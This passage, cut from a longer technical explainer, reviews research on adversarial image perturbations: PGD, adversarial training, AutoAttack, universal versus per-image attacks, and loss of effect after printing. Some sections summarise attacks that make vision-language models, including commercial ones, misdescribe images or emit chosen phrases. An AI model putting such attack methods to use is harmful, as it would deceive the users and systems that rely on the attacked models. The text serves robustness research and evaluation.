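| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (−2, 2) |
| (1, −0.5) | −2 | (−3.5, 2) |
| (1, −1) | −3 | (−5, 2) |

At (0.5, 0.5), the derivative for b has changed from negative to positive, so the attack starts lowering the second pixel instead of raising it. The model misclassifies the image after two steps. From the third step on, the attack would push a above 1, so clipping keeps it at 1.

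The result can also depend on the starting point. From (−0.5, 0.9), a step of 0.5 followed by clipping leads to (−1, 1), where the margin is −1. The attack gets stuck there because any small move within the budget would raise the margin. The image is still misclassified, but if the margin were 1.5 higher everywhere, it would be classified correctly at (−1, 1) and misclassified only at the other corner, (1, −1). Random restarts reduce the risk of ending up in the wrong corner.

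*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the repeated signed step as the basic iterative method. It starts from the original picture, changes each value by one brightness level per step, and takes 20 steps for a budget of 16. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, a single step roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets up to 32 reduced it little further. The iterative method lowered accuracy more than the single step at every budget below 48. The difference is much greater for targeted attacks. When Carlini and Wagner gave Inception v3 random target labels, a single step succeeded on 2 per cent of pictures, whatever its size, while repeated small steps succeeded on 99 per cent.

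In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) added the random starting points and used them to test how much restarts change the outcome. For each of several pictures, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, and that a model that withstands PGD would withstand other gradient attacks too.

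### Training against the attack

This conclusion gave them a defence, adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after the worst change within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training pictures, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The developer computes new perturbations for the next batch using the updated weights. The idea dates back to the L-BFGS attack, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that L-BFGS took too much computation to run inside the training loop.

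The attack used in training has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on single-step perturbations with a large budget became robust only to that narrow set of patterns and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large, because small ones trained against PGD assigned every picture the same label.

A large CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.2 per cent of test pictures correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255, it labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under the single-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under 20. These last three figures measure its robust accuracy, the share of pictures it still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a better attack can only lower it.

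### AutoAttack

Over the next few years, many papers reported defences with high robust accuracy under PGD, but other researchers then broke many of them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace these overestimates of robustness to the way PGD is usually run. The step size is fixed, and the result depends heavily on its value. The loss also levels off after a few steps, so a test with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one with 50.

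Cross-entropy also leads to the rounding problem described earlier, in which a very confident model's gradient becomes exactly zero. A developer can cause this by scaling up the model's scores, which doesn't make the model any harder to fool. Multiplying all the scores in the dog example by 100 leaves every label the same, but "dog" now leads "wolf" by 80, and its probability differs from 1 by only about 10⁻³⁵. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem, where nearly all the gradient entries were zero. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

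They fix this with a loss that doesn't depend on scale, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the dog picture, this ratio is 0.8/4.0 = 0.2 both before and after the multiplication. They also automate the step size. The attack starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. Across 43 defended models, the new step rule lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.8 to 54.0 per cent with cross-entropy. Adding the new loss lowered it to 48.5 per cent, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule.

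AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- automated PGD with cross-entropy;
- automated PGD with a targeted version of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change, also with nine targets;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and sends the model up to 5,000 queries per picture.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack is included for models whose gradients are useless to an attacker. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, since an attack designed for a particular defence may still do better.

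AutoAttack remains the usual benchmark, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable one. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the accuracy of 11 adversarially robust ImageNet classifiers was between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. The gap can change how models rank. One model was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4 against 46.0 per cent) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4 against 43.1 per cent).

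### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its entries in July 2026:

| Models | Budget | Correct, unaltered pictures | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| ImageNet, most robust | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
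| ImageNet, average of 30 | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

An undefended model has almost no robust accuracy at these budgets. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 on all 1,000 of their pictures, and the largest change to any value in a picture averaged 0.004, or one brightness step, which is a quarter of the ImageNet budget in the table. Adversarial training therefore helps substantially, but attacks within four brightness steps can still raise the most robust ImageNet model's error rate from 21 to 38 per cent.

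The protection also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. According to Bunzel, the robust ImageNet models score 8.5 points lower on average than undefended models of the same architecture, and the most robust one scores 12.2 points lower than the best undefended model. The best CIFAR-10 result has risen from 45.8 to 75.3 per cent since 2017, even though the newer figure was measured with AutoAttack, a harder test than the 20 steps of PGD used for the older one. Recent progress is difficult to judge because the newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024.

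### Models that take pictures and text

The same procedure works on a model that answers in text, provided the attacker can express the aim as a loss. These models write an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time and give every possible next token a probability. The attacker can choose a complete answer, such as "This is an ambulance", and add up the cross-entropy of its tokens. PGD then lowers this sum, using gradients that run back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels. An untargeted attack instead raises the loss of the correct answer. Both attacks take a lot of computation, because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the entire model.

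Attacking only the encoder's output and ignoring the text takes less computation. The attacker picks a second picture, say of an ambulance, and records the features that the encoder computes for it. PGD then alters a picture of a tank until its features are close to the ambulance's, as measured by the average squared difference. The attack doesn't use the language model, so the attacker needs neither its weights nor the user's question, but the optimisation also doesn't test what the model will answer.

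Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this in August 2026 on four open models. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, paired each with another at random for the targeted attack, and ran 50 steps per picture. For the untargeted attack, they pushed the features as far as possible from the original ones. That attack has to start from a very slightly noisy picture, because at the original the difference is zero and so is its gradient. Each model then described the altered picture in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the description matched the target or, for the untargeted attack, differed from the original description. With a budget of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, the success rates were:

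| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

The perturbation limit is generous at nearly 13 brightness steps, three times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet. The untargeted figures also lack a control, because Zini and colleagues don't report how often the judge found a difference when the picture contained only harmless noise. Even without an attack, two one-sentence descriptions can differ because the model mentions another detail.

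The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but the attacks may have failed because the search missed suitable perturbations, not because too few existed. Quadrupling the perturbation budget to 0.20 reduced the success rate from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The paper's text also describes signed steps in the search, but its pseudocode follows the gradient without taking its sign.

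Attacking only the encoder takes less memory and time because the encoders are small, with between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the models' parameters. On a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, it reduced memory use from 44–47 per cent to 13–16 per cent for the two models that Zini and colleagues measured, Qwen2.5-VL and Granite-Vision. On Qwen2.5-VL, one adversarial picture took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes, so the exact speedup is unknown. The paper also doesn't compare the two methods' success rates on the same pictures. The savings should grow with the size of the language model. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the small one, but the encoder makes up only 0.9 per cent of its parameters.

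## Why do per-image perturbations succeed more often than universal ones?

With the same model, pictures and budget, the best universal perturbation can't fool more pictures than the best perturbations chosen separately for each one. An attacker who chooses separately is free to pick the universal pattern every time, so he can always match its result and may improve on it. In symbols,

max over δ of [average of s(x, δ)] ≤ average of [max over δ of s(x, δ)].

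For the same budget, the best universal perturbation can't succeed more often than the best per-image perturbations, since max_δ avg_x s(x, δ) ≤ avg_x max_δ s(x, δ). Here avg_x is the average over the images x, every δ lies within the budget, and s(x, δ) is 1 if the model misclassifies x + δ and 0 if it doesn't. The inequality also holds if s is the loss. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) treat the universal attack as the per-image attack with the added restriction that δ must be the same for every image.

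The inequality does not determine the size of the gap, which may be zero. The size depends on how much the changes needed for different images conflict.

### A dog, a wolf and one shared pattern

Suppose a model nearly mistakes a certain dog for a wolf and a certain wolf for a dog. Each picture has two pixels, and a and b are the changes to them, each between −ε and ε. The margins are

dog: 1 − (2a + b)
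wolf: 1 − (−2a + b).

Raising the first pixel makes both pictures look more like wolves to the model, which lowers the dog's margin but raises the wolf's. Raising the second pixel lowers both margins.

With separate perturbations, the attacker uses (ε, ε) for the dog and (−ε, ε) for the wolf. Both margins become 1 − 3ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 1/3. A shared perturbation (a, b) must satisfy both 2a + b > 1 and −2a + b > 1. Adding these gives 2b > 2, so b, and therefore ε, must be greater than 1. At ε = 0.5, the shared perturbation (0.5, 0.5) lowers the dog's margin to −0.5 but raises the wolf's to 1.5.

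| Budget ε | Pictures fooled separately | Pictures fooled by the best shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Above 1 | 2 | 2 |

The success rates differ only at intermediate budgets. Both attacks fail if the budget is very small, and both succeed if it is large enough. A universal attack can therefore have a high success rate and still need a much larger budget than a per-image attack, three times as large in this example. On ImageNet, according to Shafahi and colleagues, universal attacks typically allowed changes of 10 brightness steps, while untargeted per-image attacks often did considerable damage to ordinary classifiers with changes of 2.

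### Building one pattern from per-image steps

The original universal attack, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, builds the shared pattern out of per-image perturbations. It starts with a pattern v of zeros and goes through a set of training pictures one at a time. If adding v to a picture x doesn't change its label, the attack uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes x + v across the decision boundary, adds this change to v, and brings v back within the budget. It repeats this over the whole set until v fools the desired share of the pictures.

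A step that helps with one picture can undo the progress on another. For the dog and the wolf at ε = 0.5, the first step is (0.4, 0.2), which brings the dog's margin to zero but raises the wolf's to 1.6. The step for the wolf is then larger and pushes the first pixel the other way. After a few rounds, the first pixel swings between about 0.17 and −0.17 while the second stays at 0.5, and the model classifies both pictures correctly, even though (0.5, 0.5) would fool it on the dog. With ε above 1, the same steps converge on (0, 1), where both margins reach zero. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge.

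It nevertheless worked well on real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation pictures. The fooling ratios, for the two budgets given earlier, were:

| Network | Largest change of 10 | Euclidean length of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
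| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The ratios on the training pictures were within about two percentage points of these, so the patterns weren't fitted to particular pictures. Even a pattern computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of the validation set.

Most of the altered pictures ended up with one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible pictures. This fits the two-pixel example, where changing the first pixel helps the attack on one picture but hinders it on the other. A universal attack must rely on changes that lower many margins at once, like raising the second pixel. One way to do that is to move pictures of many classes towards the same few labels.

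The paper doesn't report per-image success rates at the same budgets, but they would probably be close to 100 per cent, since Carlini and Wagner's attack on Inception v3 always succeeded with much smaller changes. If so, the original universal patterns failed on between 6 and 22 per cent of pictures for which an individually computed perturbation would have worked with a budget of 10.

### The same generator, with and without the picture

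A fair comparison needs the same model, budget and method of attack. Poursaeed and colleagues came closest to this with their generator, a network that produces perturbations. For the universal attack, they drew a random pattern once and always gave the generator this pattern as its input. For the image-dependent attack, the input was the picture itself. The rest of the procedure was nearly the same:

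1. The generator turns its input into a perturbation.
2. A scaling step shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the budget.
3. The attack adds it to a picture and clips the result to the pixel scale.
4. The classifier computes its scores for the altered picture.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the attack's loss through the classifier to the generator, and training adjusts the generator's weights. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

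For targeted attacks, the loss is the log of the cross-entropy for the target label. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues either maximised the log of the cross-entropy for the correct label or targeted the label the classifier considered least likely.

Both attacks targeted Inception-v3 with a budget of 10/255, and their targeted success rates were averaged over ten randomly drawn labels. The universal patterns succeeded on 52.0 per cent of validation pictures and the image-dependent perturbations on 89.1 per cent. The paper doesn't state whether both averages use the same ten labels, but the choice of labels can't account for the gap, because image-dependent perturbations also did better on the two labels with separate results for both attacks. They succeeded on 95.0 per cent of pictures for "knot" and 90.6 per cent for "teapot", compared with 63.6 and 62.2 per cent for the universal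 patterns.

The gap was smaller on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from cars. Here the model under attack, FCN-8s, assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. The attacker wanted it to output one particular map of classes for every scene, and success is the share of pixels that received the class on this map:

| Budget | Universal | Image-dependent | Difference |
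|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 79.5% | 87.0% | 7.5 points |
| 10/255 | 92.1% | 96.3% | 4.2 points |
| 20/255 | 97.2% | 98.2% | 1.0 point |

The gap shrinks as the budget grows, as expected from the two-pixel example. These are percentages of pixels rather than images, so they aren't comparable with the Inception-v3 results. Street scenes also share a layout, with the road at the bottom and the sky at the top, so some pixels would match the target map without any attack, but Poursaeed and colleagues don't say how many.

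Image-dependent perturbations also beat the universal pattern in an untargeted attack on Cityscapes, where success was measured by how far the overlap between the predicted and correct regions fell. At a budget of 5, the overlap fell to 6.9 per cent with image-dependent perturbations and 12.8 per cent with the universal pattern. At a budget of 20, it fell to 0.4 and 2.1 per cent respectively.

One result goes the other way. In the untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 10/255, the fooling ratios were:

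| Network | Universal | Image-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

The result for VGG-16 doesn't contradict the inequality, which concerns the best possible perturbations, not those a trained generator finds. The image-dependent generator would have scored 83.7 per cent if it had produced the universal pattern for every image, so its training missed at least one better solution. Poursaeed and colleagues also observed that the untargeted image-dependent generator converged on simple patterns that could change the prediction for most images, so it apparently tailored its perturbations very little. The generator also has to produce each perturbation in a single pass, without testing it on the classifier, while PGD recomputes the gradient after every step.

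### What the two kinds of perturbation do to the scores

A perturbation is a list of pixel values, so a researcher can feed it to the network without the picture. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) used this to test whether the picture or the perturbation has more influence on the combined result. They recorded the network's scores for all 1,000 classes on the picture alone, the perturbation alone and their sum. They then calculated how strongly the scores for the sum correlate with those for the picture and those for the perturbation. The correlation is 1 if two lists of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

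To test this measure, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96 per cent of these, that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*, give the following results for a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, on VGG-19:

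| Added to the photograph | Correlation with the photograph's scores | Correlation with the perturbation's scores | Resulting label (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet (99.98%) |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier (6%) |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion (100%) |
| Image-dependent, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw (50%) |
| Image-dependent, targeted | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion (8%) |

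When a universal pattern is added to the lorikeet picture, the network's scores are close to those for the pattern alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal pattern contains features of its own and that the picture acts like noise added to it. An image-dependent perturbation, by contrast, has little effect without the picture it was made for. The untargeted one kept most scores nearly proportional to those for the original lorikeet picture but raised another parrot's score above the lorikeet's. On two other networks, the same kind of attack caused a space shuttle to be classified as an airliner and a water tower as a beacon.

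Tailoring is so effective partly because an image-dependent attack can use whichever rival class is already close for that picture, so it only has to overcome a small difference. A universal pattern can't rely on a particular rival being close, so it needs features strong enough to outweigh the contents of most pictures. It fails when a picture's own features are unusually strong. The supplement shows a photograph of a pineapple that VGG-19 still labelled "pineapple" with more than 99.9 per cent probability after a universal pattern was added. The pineapple's features also outweighed those of a jeep when Zhang and colleagues added a photograph of one.

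The comparison is slightly uneven, because the targeted universal perturbation produced "sea lion" with a probability of 100 per cent and the image-dependent one with 8 per cent. A perturbation that barely changes the label naturally leaves more of the original scores in place. A fairer test would compare perturbations that reach the same probability. The correlations for perturbed pictures also come from a handful of examples, though the trend was the same on all three networks in the supplement.

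If pictures act like noise and the particular ones hardly matter, an attacker should be able to compute a universal pattern without the model's training photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found that other photographs worked. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, a shorter account of the same research, reports an average targeted success rate on VGG-16 of 75.0 per cent with ImageNet pictures and 73.4 per cent with pictures from Places365, a collection of scenes. But patterns computed on Gaussian noise or plain white backgrounds for VGG-19 produced the target label "sea lion" on at most 0.1 per cent of pictures, against 74.8 per cent for patterns computed on ImageNet. The attack needs varied, realistic pictures to find a pattern that still works when added to them.

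### How far better universal attacks close the gap

Later universal attacks dropped the sequence of DeepFool steps and followed the average gradient over a batch of pictures. The choice of what to average matters, because an average can improve without the model misclassifying any more pictures. In the dog-and-wolf example, the average margin is 1 − b for any value of a. An attack that minimised it at ε = 0.5 could stop at (0, 0.5), where the model still classifies both pictures correctly.

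Averaging the cross-entropy has the opposite problem. It has no upper limit, so a perturbation could achieve a very high average by making the model extremely wrong about one picture. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each picture's loss at a constant β:

capped loss = min(J(x + δ), β).

Once a picture's loss reaches β, raising it further doesn't help the attack. This method reduced the accuracy of several ImageNet networks to below 20 per cent and computed the pattern 13 times as fast as the original algorithm. Benz and colleagues use the margin instead of the loss, and stop lowering it for a picture once another class's score exceeds the correct class's by a set amount.

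Zhang and colleagues' survey of universal attacks lists the untargeted fooling ratios of later methods. NAG trains a generator that can produce many different patterns, DF-UAP is the method of Benz and colleagues, and Cos-UAP uses a loss based on the similarity between two lists of scores:

| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAG (2018) | 96.4% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
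| DF-UAP (2020) | 96.2% | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Cos-UAP (2021) | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |

On VGG-16, the best fooling rate for a universal perturbation rose from 78.3 to 97.4 per cent in five years, so a perfect per-image attack could fool at most another 2.6 per cent of pictures. The image-dependent generator's 80.8 per cent on the same network was poor by comparison, since one pattern for all pictures can do much better. The usual budget for these attacks is 10/255.

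Newer methods also need fewer pictures. With ten ImageNet pictures, Zhang and colleagues computed a targeted pattern that changed VGG-16's labels for 87.1 per cent of pictures and produced the target label for 66.0 per cent. With the full training set, the figures were 93.6 and 82.6 per cent.

However, the gap is still wide for targeted attacks. DF-UAP's average success over eight target labels ranged from 48.6 per cent on AlexNet to 75.0 per cent on VGG-16. For the target label "knot" on Inception-v3, it reached 67.8 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent for the universal generator and 95.0 per cent for the image-dependent one. A targeted universal attack can't send each picture to whichever wrong label is easiest, so the conflicts between pictures matter more.

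### Models trained to resist

The largest gap appears on models that developers have trained against attacks. Per-image adversarial training lowers the average of each picture's worst loss. Shafahi and colleagues instead lower the worst average:

minimise over θ the max over δ of [average of J(θ, x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The two objectives are the two sides of the inequality at the start of this section. Because a single δ applies to all images, the developer can keep it and improve it gradually throughout training. For each batch, the method updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then moves δ by one signed step to raise that loss. This avoids running PGD for every batch, so training takes only twice as long as usual.

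An earlier defence by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had worked less well. They computed ten universal patterns in advance and added them to half of the training pictures while retraining VGG-F. A new universal pattern still had a fooling ratio of 76.2 per cent, down from 93.7 per cent before retraining. According to the survey, this is because a network trained on fixed patterns learns to resist only those patterns.

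Shafahi and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 models with universal patterns, using a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Correct, unaltered pictures | Correct under the universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image, single-step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-image, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal, signed steps | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The universal attack lowered the PGD-trained model's accuracy by only about one point, whereas 20 steps of per-image PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model by more than 41 points. These are separate experiments, but they used the same budget, and the models' accuracies on unaltered pictures were nearly identical. One possible explanation is that adversarial training removes most of the weaknesses that pictures share, like the second pixel in the example, but leaves many that are specific to a single picture.

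A model that withstands per-image attacks also withstands universal attacks with the same budget, because a per-image attacker could use the universal pattern, but protection against universal attacks doesn't guarantee protection against per-image ones. PGD training, which defends against per-image attacks, also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 8 points, while universal training lowered it by less than 2.

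### Models that take pictures and text

In research on models that answer in text, "universal" can describe a perturbation that works across many pictures or a single picture that works across many questions. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the first meaning in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. For each target image, they computed one perturbation meant to make commercial models describe any picture as if it showed the target.

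For each target, they used 20 pictures in the optimisation and 30 others for testing, with a budget of 16/255. The attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered picture and the target above 0.3. They compared the per-image FOA-Attack, a universal version of it (labelled "UAP" in the paper) and their own universal method, TarVRoM-Attack. On the pictures used in the optimisation, the success rates were:

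| Model | Per-image | Universal version | TarVRoM-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 66.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 85.4% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| Claude | 18.0% | 13.8% | 25.0% |

The first two columns are the closest comparison, because both attacks use the same optimisation method. Tailoring the perturbation to each image increased the success rate on all three models, by 26 points on GPT-4o. TarVRoM-Attack did better than the per-image attack on Claude, which is consistent with the inequality, as the VGG-16 result was. The attackers had no access to the commercial models' weights and computed all the perturbations on other models, so none was the best possible against Claude.

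On the 30 unseen pictures, the per-image perturbations succeeded against GPT-4o only 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 38.0 per cent for the universal version and 61.7 per cent for TarVRoM-Attack. The per-image attack would normally compute a new perturbation for each picture, so this low rate isn't a defect of the attack.

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of pictures that share a perturbation. The results for the universal version of FOA-Attack on GPT-4o were:

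| Pictures in the optimisation | Success on these pictures | Success on unseen pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 72.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 73.0% | 23.3% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 38.0% |

A perturbation optimised on two pictures works nearly as well on them as a per-image perturbation does, and nearly as badly on other pictures. Perturbations optimised on more pictures lose most of their advantage on those pictures and start to work on others. The success rates for two pictures probably come from few attempts, because those on the optimised pictures are all multiples of 5 per cent.

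A similarity of 0.3 is a lenient criterion. When the description had to contain all three keywords for the target, the attacks ranked the same on GPT-4o, but their success rates fell to 20.1 per cent for the per-image attack, 10.5 per cent for its universal version and 14.0 per cent for TarVRoM-Attack.

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) starts from an attack that is universal in the second sense, in which one picture should produce the attacker's chosen phrase whatever the user asks. Liu and Lao transferred the signal from such pictures to ordinary photographs and compared four open models' answers with and without the attack, for 6,615 pairs in total. The answers differed noticeably in 66.4 per cent of pairs, but only 0.756 per cent contained anything related to the chosen phrase. Success rates for attacks on text answers therefore depend heavily on whether any changed answer counts. Liu and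 Lao didn't compare per-picture attacks with universal ones, so their results don't show how much a per-picture attack would gain.

### Success against cost

Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, state that perturbations for single samples are generally more effective because they exploit weaknesses specific to each sample, but that they must be computed anew each time. Their experiments compare universal attacks only with one another, so they don't measure this difference. The version of the universal perturbation they recommend took 553 seconds to compute on one graphics processor.

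For comparison, the encoder attack by Zini and colleagues took about 100 seconds per picture. At these rates, a universal pattern would take less total time after six pictures, although the models and hardware were different. A trained generator removes most of this disadvantage of image-dependent perturbations. The one built by Poursaeed and colleagues took 0.28 milliseconds per perturbation on Inception-v3.

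The generator still needs the picture before it can produce the perturbation, but an attacker can prepare a universal pattern before knowing what the camera will see. This makes universal patterns useful to an attacker who has no time to compute a perturbation or can't see the picture in advance, even when they fool the model on fewer pictures. They also tolerate small shifts better.

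## How much of the effect is lost when the image is rotated, shifted or resized?

The loss can be very small or nearly total. When researchers printed and photographed adversarial pictures, between 5 and 93 per cent of the successful attacks stopped working, depending mainly on how the attacker computed the perturbation. To compare such figures, we need a common measure, and we need to know whether the whole altered picture moved or only the perturbation.

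### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial pictures that a model labels correctly again after a transformation T, such as a rotation. If #[…] stands for the number of pictures that meet the conditions in the brackets, the rate is

d = #[f(x) = y, f(x + δ) ≠ y, f(T(x + δ)) = y] / #[f(x) = y, f(x + δ) ≠ y].

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 80 of those 90. When those 80 are rotated by 5 degrees, the model labels 60 correctly, gives 12 a new wrong label and 8 the same wrong label as before. The destruction rate is 60/80, or 75 per cent. It excludes the 20 pictures that the model mislabelled from the start or on which the attack failed.

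This rate understates the loss for a targeted attacker. Only 8 of the 80 pictures still produce the chosen label, so 90 per cent of the targeted successes are lost.

The transformation itself can also cause errors. If the model mislabels 8 of the same 80 pictures when they are rotated but not perturbed, a destruction rate of about 90 per cent would mean that the attack had no remaining effect. A good test therefore also measures accuracy on unperturbed pictures after the same transformation.

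### Moving the picture or only the perturbation

Most tests transform the whole altered picture, so the model's input is T(x + δ). The picture and the perturbation stay aligned with each other, but both move relative to the pixel grid. Other tests transform only the perturbation, so the input is x + T(δ).

A row of four pixels shows the difference. Here the perturbation darkens the first pixel by 3 and brightens the second by 3, and a value that leaves the row on the right comes back in on the left:

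| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 50, 200, 50, 50 |
| With the perturbation | 47, 203, 50, 50 |
| Both shifted right by one pixel | 50, 47, 203, 50 |
| Only the perturbation shifted | 50, 197, 53, 50 |

When the picture and the perturbation move together, the bright pixel is still 3 steps brighter than in the original, but when only the perturbation moves, it darkens that pixel instead. Cameras, scanners and image editors move the whole picture, so only a test that moves both shows how well an attack would work in practice. Moving the perturbation alone shows how much it depends on the exact position of the picture's contents.

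### Printed and photographed pictures

Kurakin and colleagues printed unaltered and adversarial pictures side by side on an office printer, then photographed the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light, without precisely controlling the angle or distance. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to find the pictures, correct the perspective and cut out each one as a square of the original size. Inception v3 then classified these squares.

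The perspective correction undoes most of the rotation, shift and change of size. The corrected image is still slightly misaligned, all its pixel values have been recomputed, and its sharpness, colour and noise have changed. The destruction rates therefore measure the combined effect of the whole process, from printing to photographing, and are of little use for estimating the effect of rotation or shifting alone.

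The study compared three attacks: the single-step fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, and a targeted version of the iterative method that aims at the label the model considers least likely. For each attack and budget, Kurakin and colleagues used 102 randomly chosen pictures. They then repeated the experiment with 102 pictures selected because the attack had already worked on them digitally, with the model at least 80 per cent confident in its answers. The destruction rates were as follows, with random pictures first and selected pictures second in each pair:

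| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 61.1% / 49.5% | 46.7% / 32.4% | 33.3% / 14.6% | 12.5% / 5.1% |
| Repeated steps | 71.7% / 80.8% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 40.4% / 60.0% |
| Repeated steps, least likely label | 82.1% / 93.1% | 90.3% / 91.9% | 86.3% / 88.9% | 72.2% / 87.5% |

All three attacks lost less of their effect when the budget was larger. The single-step attack kept the most of its effect, although it was the weakest before printing. With a budget of 16 and randomly chosen pictures, Inception v3 correctly labelled 36 per cent of the single-step pictures both in digital form and in photographs. For the attack aimed at the least likely label, the figure rose from 1 per cent in digital form to 60 per cent in photographs, so the single-step attack was the stronger of the two after printing.

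Selecting pictures on which the attack had worked with high confidence helped the single-step attack but hurt both iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes that printing and photographing destroy. An attacker who tests only on a computer could therefore choose an attack and pictures that are less effective once the pictures are printed and photographed.

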